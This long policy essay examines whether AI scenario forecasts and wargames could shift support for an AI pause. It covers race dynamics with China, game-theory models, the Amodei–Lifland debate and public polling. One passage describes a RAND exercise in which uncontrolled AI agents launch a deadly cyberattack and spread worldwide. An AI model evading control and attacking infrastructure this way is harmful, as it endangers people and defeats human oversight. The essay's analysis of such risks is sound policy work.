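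Participants disagreed about China in line with their beliefs about risk. Those who thought falling behind China was a bigger danger than any threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. So some participants still preferred an agreement to a race after hearing the most alarming news about Chinese AI that the designers could think of. Predd and colleagues do not say how many. Participants' views on China may instead have shaped their beliefs about risk, since someone who wants to race for other reasons has a motive to play down the danger.

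In *Infinite Potential*, another report in the series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a game scenario they ran four times, in which the danger comes from AI itself. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the government confirms that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

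Before the players knew who was behind the attack, they found that their best options ruled one another out. If China had attacked, it was an act of war, and America should move forcefully to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, America would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had, the two countries would have to work together quickly to lock down their networks.

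This matters for the race argument because the players were prepared to drop their hostility to China within a week of game time once they had a worse enemy. But the designers told them for certain that AI was to blame. In a real crisis, an official who suspects China could go on suspecting it for months, and in AI 2027 China steals an American model before anyone loses control of AI.

The players asked mostly for ways to cope with a crisis: quick government analysis of dangerous AI systems, tougher infrastructure, backup communications and a response plan written in advance. None of these would slow AI development much. RAND's design partly explains these requests. Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI will probably develop through crises, because the government is unlikely to deal with the problem mainly by acting in advance, so they set out to learn which capabilities and plans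 people wished they had. Some of RAND's exercises also ask how the crisis could have been prevented, and a pause would come up more naturally there.

Smith and colleagues list 50 participants in total across the four runs, of whom 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one run were officials, while another run had one official among 12 players. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and at the end the facilitator asked the players to reconsider their first decisions. This can show whether new facts changed their advice within the game, but not whether anyone went back to work with a different view of AI.

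### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a longer game from researchers in Britain and America, centres on the AI race. Two teams play countries, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and allocate research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep some choices secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

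The games tended to go badly in similar ways. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. They usually sided with their own country. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Stealing an opponent's models or methods was among the most common moves. Good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but governments usually had to impose this on their companies, and deception was common even then.

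Opponents of a pause could cite these games as evidence that agreements fail, and supporters could cite them as evidence that racing ends in war. Both uses call for caution because a facilitator decides what happens when a player nationalises a company or how safe a new system turns out to be, and the three facilitators had helped to design the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions. AI 2027 also drew on tabletop exercises, so the resemblance between its plot and these games does not independently confirm either.

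The clearest change of mind Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe is their own. After years of running the game, they say they worry much more about a race, and particularly about a war starting over AI. They have also grown more accepting of the idea that China might "win", especially if an agreement protects Western countries' autonomy. That contradicts the race argument, which treats a Chinese victory as worth almost any risk to avoid. But three people who already worked on AI risk are a poor sample, and their opinions could have changed for many reasons between 2020 and 2024, including the release of ChatGPT. They also watched the race go wrong dozens of times, whereas a busy official might play once.

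Few of their players resembled the officials who would decide on a pause. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already work on AI risk. The other groups came mostly from universities, training courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not list government among the types of group. They mentioned a separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants, which was still forthcoming in 2024. This would be more useful than further accounts of how the games went, particularly if it covered players' views on policy as well as risk.

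### Asking the players

RAND could find out fairly cheaply whether its exercises change support for a pause. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises on a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, or about 12 in each. At that size, 200 exercises would reach about 2,400 people. RAND could ask all of them whether they favoured a verified joint pause, with a randomly chosen half of the exercises answering before playing and the other half afterwards. Any difference between the halves larger than chance would explain would come from the exercise.

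People who attend the same exercise often have similar jobs, and they influence one another, so 12 answers from one room are worth less than 12 from strangers. The usual correction is to divide the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each exercise and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.1 (an invented figure), this comes to 2.1, and the 2,400 participants count as about 1,140. With half of those in each group, the formula used earlier for a test of AI 2027 gives a detectable difference of about 8 points. If only a third of the players were officials, as in the cyberattack scenario, the figure for officials alone would be about 11 points. That is much better than the 27 points that a survey of 111 officials could detect.

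To find out whether its exercise changes participants' views, RAND would have to ask for their own opinions, since someone who has spent two hours playing the secretary of defense may answer in that role. It would also have to ask again some months later, because first reactions may not last. *The Day After* left Reagan greatly depressed on 10 October 1983, but by 18 November he planned to use the film to defend his policy.

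## Would a country that paused lose the race?

An official who leaves one of RAND's exercises badly frightened still has to answer the question that Vance put to Douthat: what if China does not stop? People who oppose a pause usually answer with the race argument. Applied to the United States, it has four premises:

1. China will not pause, whatever the United States does.
2. China can catch up while the United States stands still.
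3. Coming second would be very costly.
4. Nobody can verify a pause.

Without the premise about verification, the argument would apply only to a unilateral pause. But none of the four premises is about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which is the reason for pausing. Someone could accept all four and still prefer coming second to joining a race that might kill everyone.

### China's aims

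In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by warning that a moratorium in America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company that had a roadmap to superintelligence and planned to invest more than $53 billion.

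When Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook for containing China, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). But as Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Because the plan combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, Beijing's rejection of it is little evidence of how it would respond to an offer on equal terms.

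Another state newspaper, China Daily, dismissed the essay but said that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone". The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* adds that Chinese regulators want AI monitored because it may go beyond human control. Beijing therefore officially recognises the danger, though it has not offered to stop any AI development.

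In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that whether a country that paused would lose the race depends on the terms of the deal. He thinks China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, and that America must be ready to threaten to hold China back to get a mutual deal. According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, Chinese analysts already expect American politicians who slow their own companies to try to slow China's too, so that nobody can accuse them of handing China a victory. These analysts also doubt that the two governments trust each other enough to agree on joint rules.

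It is also unclear how much the Chinese government wants superintelligence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents on distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the answers of another. Citing that review, NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories has less reason to take risks for superintelligence, although Beijing may want both.

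China would very probably not pause just because America did. No American government has offered China a pause on equal terms, so the claim that nothing America did would persuade China to pause is a guess.

### The American lead

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites this estimate in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* but would add about two months to the gap, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

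The gap between American and Chinese AI models may be growing. In late November 2026, the best public American model scored 65 on an index of AI capabilities and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter rules on chips and distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

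A country could easily lose a lead of seven months. But Chinese companies are this close partly because they follow American ones, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training material a few months later, when it is cheaper. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that America's top AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as China's, which would normally give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation recovers about half of it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have also warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

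If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that America would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or automated AI research. The think tank's figures help explain why. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. American companies would therefore lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power. This assumes that computing power will keep mattering as it has in the past.

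But ChinaTalk is writing about slowdowns. In a full pause America makes no progress, so any Chinese progress narrows the gap. If Chinese companies moved at half America's pre-pause pace once they had nobody to follow (an invented figure), they would close a seven-month lead in 14 months. A six-month pause would leave America ahead, but a ten-year pause almost certainly would not.

China is also closest in coding, the skill that matters most because it lets AI speed up AI research. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies have learned more from American models in coding than in any other skill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut by 90 to 99 percent the data that distillers collect from other companies' models to train their own. However, programmers who use an AI to write code have to see what it does, so a Chinese company can train on those actions even if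 it never sees the model's reasoning.

### The cost of coming second

President Trump said in September that whoever wins at AI wins, Exame reports. The claim is stronger if AI can take over AI research, because a lead of a few months could then widen until one country has superintelligence and its rival does not. Aschenbrenner expected this to be a decisive military advantage. An American who agrees with Aschenbrenner will make great sacrifices to stop China from having it.

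Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, doubts that a lead is worth so much. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. Experience so far supports him, since China has been about seven months behind for some time and the United States has not come to dominate it militarily.

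Supporters of racing can reply that today's AI is not superintelligence, and that the lead will matter once AI can improve itself. Bauschard responds by asking why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other strengths. The power that would make winning so valuable would also make losing control more likely. An official who believes superintelligence would be both overwhelmingly powerful and obedient needs a separate reason to think it would obey.

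Bauschard still agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. A moderate downside makes a unilateral pause unattractive if racing adds little to the danger.

### Checking a pause

Amodei wrote in September that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk that the government secretly breaks the rules, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* When the AI Futures Project had earlier tried to write a story about a joint pause, it found that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist.

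Inspectors could look for chips, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced ones. China cannot make enough of them, and Chinese analysts privately admit that their country's companies would suffer greatly without American chips, Hindustan Times reports. But Washington has only recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent American chips to Chinese companies, and smugglers bring other chips into China. If America has trouble tracing chips that its own companies designed, it would have more trouble proving that none of them was training a forbidden model. Better training methods would make this even harder, because cheating would take fewer chips.

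China would want to check on America too, perhaps more urgently, because American companies have most of the computing power. Those companies might resist Chinese inspectors, since some already seem to hold back from American evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators do not seem to be getting all of it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

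Inspectors might miss some violations of a pause. How much this matters depends on how tempted countries are to cheat, and some arithmetic shows that a country is less tempted the more it fears AI.

### Two countries

Suppose two equally matched countries each choose whether to race or pause. All the numbers here are invented. Winning alone is worth 40, losing is worth −40, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each side. If both pause, each gets 0.

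If only one country races, there is a catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the racer wins. If both race, the probability is q, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. On average, a country then gets:

- 40(1 − p) − 1,000p if it races while the other pauses
- −40(1 − p) − 1,000p if it pauses while the other races
- −1,000q if both race, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out

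Three pairs of probabilities give three different games:

| What a country gets if | p = 2%, q = 4% | p = 10%, q = 12% | p = 10%, q = 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other pauses | 19.2 | −64 | −64 |
| Both race | −40 | −120 | −160 |
| It pauses and the other races | −59.2 | −136 | −136 |

When the risks are 2 and 4 percent, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −40, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from a joint pause.

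Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if one country races and 12 percent if both do. If one country pauses, the other does better to pause too, because racing alone would bring it a loss of 64. But if one country races, the other loses 136 by pausing and only 120 by racing. Each country therefore pauses only if it expects the other to pause. If the risk when both race is 16 percent instead, joining the race adds so much risk that a country does better to pause even if its rival races.

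Ruth Adler, the invented Senate adviser, raised her estimate of the risk from 2 to 10 percent after reading AI 2027. If she thinks that American participation adds only a little to the danger, she now sees the race as a game in which each country pauses only if the other does, rather than as a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, it makes sense for her to tell the pollster that she opposes a unilateral pause but supports a verified joint one, and her answers don't show that she misunderstood the scenario.

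Becoming more frightened would not necessarily change her answer about a unilateral pause. In this example, a country should pause alone only if

q > p + 0.04(1 − p)

When p is 10 percent, q has to be above 13.6 percent for a unilateral pause to be the better choice. If Adler came to believe that a race by China alone had a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, q would have to be above 52 percent. If q were 51 percent, she should still race, even though she would be terrified. Her decision depends on how much danger America adds by taking part, and hardly at all on the total danger.

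A scenario can change this belief too. AI 2027's account of the stolen model and the cut corners might convince a reader that most of the danger comes from America's own participation, and that a unilateral pause would remove much of it. But someone who remembers mainly that China was a few months behind could conclude the opposite.

Fear does reduce how much verification a country needs. With risks of 10 and 12 percent, racing costs a country 64 if its rival turns out to have paused, and saves it 16 if its rival is racing. If t is the chance that the rival pauses, a country should pause when

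64t > 16(1 − t)

or when t is above 20 percent. With risks of 5 and 7 percent, the same calculation gives 60 percent. A government that is very afraid of AI could accept a treaty with quite poor inspections.

With risks of 2 and 4 percent, each country would cheat even if it were certain that the other had stopped, because cheating is worth 19.2. Good inspections are therefore most necessary when people are least worried about AI. A joint pause can still work at these risks if inspectors catch cheating early enough for the other country to start racing again. Cheating then leads to a race worth −40, so both countries do better by keeping to the agreement.

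The example assumes that the countries are equally matched, but America is ahead. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that does not end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 24(1 − q) − 1,000q to America. With q at 1 percent, that is about 14, so America prefers racing to a joint pause. With q at 4 percent, it is about −17, so America prefers the joint pause. It still should not pause alone if p is 2 percent, because that would be worth −59.2. A scenario forecast could therefore persuade a leading country to support a verified joint pause, even though a unilateral pause would still be irrational.

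### Formal race models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a well-known 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors give up safety for speed. As Roussel and colleagues describe the model, the danger rises when competitors know more about one another's progress, and probably when there are more of them. Later researchers, including Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argued that the race is a problem of trust, in which each side would stop if it believed the other would.

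Roussel and colleagues include both possibilities in one model. In their model, the harm from a catastrophe can be much greater than the benefit of winning, which the 2016 model did not allow. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which advocates the moratorium they model, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. But the formulas are in an appendix, so anyone can check them.

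A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses has none. Racing also improves a country's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how unsure everyone is about what superintelligence requires. B measures the size of this boost. If L is the chance that a country would lose to its rival when both make the same choice, it should pause when its rival pauses if

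C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1

and it should pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For two equally matched enemies (L = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (B = 1.5), the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, so if W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

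These three results match the three games in the two-country example, but Roussel and colleagues' model is more favourable to a unilateral pause. On their scale, the catastrophe in the two-country example would be a loss of 12, well above 8.9, so a country would pause alone. In their model, the risk is 15 percent when both countries race and about 12 percent when only one does. With those risks, a country in the two-country example would keep racing if its rival did.

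In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses can still win. It has an 18 percent chance of beating an equally matched rival that keeps racing. A country with an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused, and it should pause alone once C passes about 1.4. Its rival should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two values "Subversion", because the country that is behind takes advantage of the leader's caution.

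Their pause is therefore closer to a short safety delay than a decades-long halt. Their assumption is reasonable if the delay uses up only part of a country's lead. The two-country example is more realistic for a longer delay, because a country that stays paused while its rival continues will eventually lose.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium easier to agree. They cite opinion polls, open letters from scientists, and the safety institutes that several countries have set up. Much of this evidence shows that people think a catastrophe is more likely than they used to, but the model fixes the likelihood at 15 percent and changes only how harmful a catastrophe would be. Setting up a safety institute also costs little, and none of those governments stopped its companies from building more capable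 AI.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei (2026) again called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

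Of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause, only the point about authoritarian states concerns the race. If China paused too, he could still oppose a pause because of AI's benefits or because he thinks AI can be made safe. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable, and suspects he would say no. An official who quotes Amodei against a unilateral pause therefore cannot assume that he would support a joint one.

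Amodei wants a law that forces companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one, and that lets an agency extend the wait. He also wants to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, which he prefers to capping computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would pair these rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and other ways to hold China back. He still wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing, but his proposed law does not depend on it.

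Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably need an agreement.

Lifland also estimates how much Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it lasted, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are middle estimates from the AI Futures Project's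 own model, and Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article that mocks Amodei's plan, reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

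Amodei and Lifland disagree less about China than about how long it will take to make AI safe. A delay of two to five months is shorter than a lead of seven to nine months, especially if Chinese companies slow down when they have less to copy. Amodei is probably right that America could delay that long without China's agreement, and ChinaTalk reaches much the same view. But if making AI safe takes many years, Lifland is right that America cannot pause alone, since even the most favourable estimate of its lead is a little over a year. According to Mowshowitz, the essay does not explain why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely. Lifland's belief that nobody will have solved the problem within a year or two is also a judgment, but acting on it would be more cautious.

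Lifland accepts part of the race argument. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, he thinks America should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down.

However, he first wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. The pause would be unilateral at first, but conditional. If America stopped for three months and China refused to negotiate, America would probably still be ahead when it resumed. The plan would become much riskier if the talks dragged on, or if American politicians found it hard to restart research they had just told voters was too dangerous to continue.

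## Does hearing the race argument lower support for slowing down?

Whether the race argument persuades people is a separate question from whether it is sound. In the experiment that comes closest to testing its effect, a message about staying ahead of China did not clearly change what Americans wanted. In polls that mention China, most voters choose safety rules over speed. But the experiment took place in 2018 and did not ask about a pause, and most of the polls are about regulation rather than a pause. In Congress, members of both parties now use the argument so often that one Republican has voiced concern about it.

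### An experiment from 2018

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at an Oxford research centre on AI governance. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. As they report in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), all respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

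About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, read nothing more. Another quarter read a nationalist message that America should invest much more in AI to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. A third group read that America and China might rush to deploy military systems they could not understand or control, along with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last group read the same passage about military systems, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking instead of Musk's. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

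Participants then rated two statements on a five-point scale. One was that America should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China on the dangers, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the answers for each group:

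| Extra message | Agreed on more military AI | Agreed on cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Dangers of an arms race (Musk) | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The nationalist message had no statistically significant effect on support for military AI or for cooperation. Support for military AI was actually slightly lower among people who read it. Support for cooperation was 2.6 points lower, but with about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of nearly nine points to a rise of three or four.

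Only the message with Musk's warning had a significant effect, and it lowered support for racing. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, though their summary says support "slightly decreases". The share who agreed fell by only three points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent is probably the fall in the average score. If answers are scored from −2 to 2 and "don't know" answers are excluded, the average drops from about 0.62 to 0.43, or about 30 percent.

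Even this effect may be due to chance. People who read Hawking's words had seen the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, yet they supported military AI as much as people who had read nothing extra. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, one for each pairing of three messages with two statements. If the comparisons were independent and no message had any effect, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time.

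Participants did not see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so support for more military AI barely predicted whether someone wanted to cooperate with China. Vance treats the race as a reason to doubt a pause, but many Americans in 2018 were apparently willing to build military AI and negotiate at the same time.

### What the experiment could not test

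Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, read about an arms race with China before answering. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested whether a further argument for racing changes the minds of people who have already read about the race. If merely mentioning China makes people less willing to hold back, it would have lowered support for cooperation in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal this effect. Similarly, messages that participants heard before June 2018 may have shaped their opinions for years, even if repeating those messages in the experiment had no effect.

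The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than four years. It was about weapons and surveillance. "Cooperation" meant joint research and common safety standards, so respondents didn't have to say whether America should stop building anything.

No one appears to have since randomly assigned people to hear the race argument and then asked them about a pause. The closest recent study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), varied the rules instead of the argument. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Participants in seven countries, including the United States and China, preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States. These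 results are consistent with public support for a joint agreement, but they don't show how that support changes after people hear a senator say that China will cheat.

A better test would combine the race argument with a scenario. Some participants would read AI 2027, some the race argument, some both and some neither. Everyone would then rate their support for a unilateral pause and for a verified joint one. If the race argument cancels out the scenario's effect, people who read both should support a pause no more than people who read only the race argument.

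Testing this would take a lot of people. Suppose AI 2027 raises support for a pause by six points on its own but has no effect when people also read the race argument. The researchers would have to estimate the difference between those two effects, which is twice as noisy as estimating a single effect with the same number of participants. They would therefore need about 8,700 people, four times the 2,200 needed for a simple test of a six-point effect. If the race argument only halved the scenario's effect, they would need about 35,000. A well-funded team could run the smaller survey with the public, but not with officials.

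### Polls that name the price

Pollsters have more often asked voters directly about the trade-off with China. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them.

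The firm had asked a similar question in March 2025. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62 percent wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", while 20 percent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. A majority also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China's progress. Most voters, then, care about the race, but not enough to give up safety rules when asked to choose.

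The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, found even larger majorities in June 2024. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried mainly about China had a good reason to choose it.

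Another AIPI question came closer to the choice that a race presents. Half of voters thought America should use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 percent wanted America to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. But the more popular option would restrain China too, so a voter could choose it and still reject any pause that China was free to ignore.

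Advocates with other interests have found similar results. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI threatens their work, commissioned a survey in which more people supported limits on AI and protection for copyright than thought it important for America to lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

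Support for leading in AI looks stronger when a survey mentions no trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND describes this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. But respondents could rate leadership highly without giving anything up for it, just as people can agree that AI should be safe without giving anything up for safety.

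A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used different wording and found that 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. People over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as people under 30. Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12 percent think America is, though most of the evidence suggests America is ahead. Voters who think China is already ahead would not see a pause as giving up an American lead, but they may be all the more anxious to catch up.

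America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, draws the opposite conclusion from its own survey. A plurality of respondents agreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI would be a greater risk to Americans' safety than rapid AI development at home. Under the heading "How to use this data", the project advises readers that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions. That may be right, but respondents' ranking of the two risks doesn't show that any of them changed their minds about restrictions. The project also acknowledges that rapid development is still a minority position.

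### When the question is about a pause

Strict rules are much easier to accept than a pause, so the polls on rules don't show whether voters would support a pause while China continued developing AI. Verasight's 2025 poll, which it sponsored itself, asked about a temporary pause but did not mention China, so it is not much help either. Nearly half of the pause's supporters were only "somewhat" in favour, and they are probably the easiest for an opponent to persuade.

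AIPI asked about stopping in several ways in June 2026, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The results in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) vary enormously with the wording:

| Sponsor | What people could choose | For stopping | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 82% | 8% |
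| Verasight | Support or oppose a temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The ban was a conditional pause, since it would have lasted only until research showed that more powerful systems were safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 45. The same voters agreed, by ten to one, that nobody should build AI smarter than humans until it can be controlled. That is hard to reconcile with their preference for standards in the last row, unless many of them thought standards would achieve the same thing. People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, which inflates the ten-to-one figure.

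AIPI's questions about data centres show the same pattern. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no special rules for its AI, 57 percent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers.

Support for a temporary ban was 42 points lower when voters could choose standards instead. Nothing in the polls or experiments suggests that mentioning China has nearly as large an effect. The availability of other options matters for officials, who rarely have to choose between a pause and doing nothing. An official who has read AI 2027 can feel that she has responded to the danger by asking for mandatory testing, tighter security or a new agency. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option. His organisation campaigns for caution, so he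 had little reason to play down support for a halt.

None of these polls compares support for a unilateral pause with support for a verified joint one, which would show how much of the resistance is about China. The best hint comes from focus groups that Engagious held in July and August 2026, where some conservative men objected that if America regulated itself, nothing would force China to do the same. These men accepted a central premise of the race argument, but most of them supported a binding international agreement that would bind China too.

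Engagious doesn't say how many men took part, and focus groups are too small to represent conservatives as a whole. The men were also discussing ordinary regulation, such as testing and a "kill switch". Still, given the logic of the race, we would expect this reaction from people who take both AI and China seriously. A poll that asked only about American rules would have counted them as opponents.

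### How the race message became routine

American politicians were talking about losing the lead in AI to China before most voters had heard of the technology. In autumn 2016, Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning against ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and other governments. The following year, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed people in American defence and technology.

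Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies soon found the message useful. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal in 2018, he told them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors.

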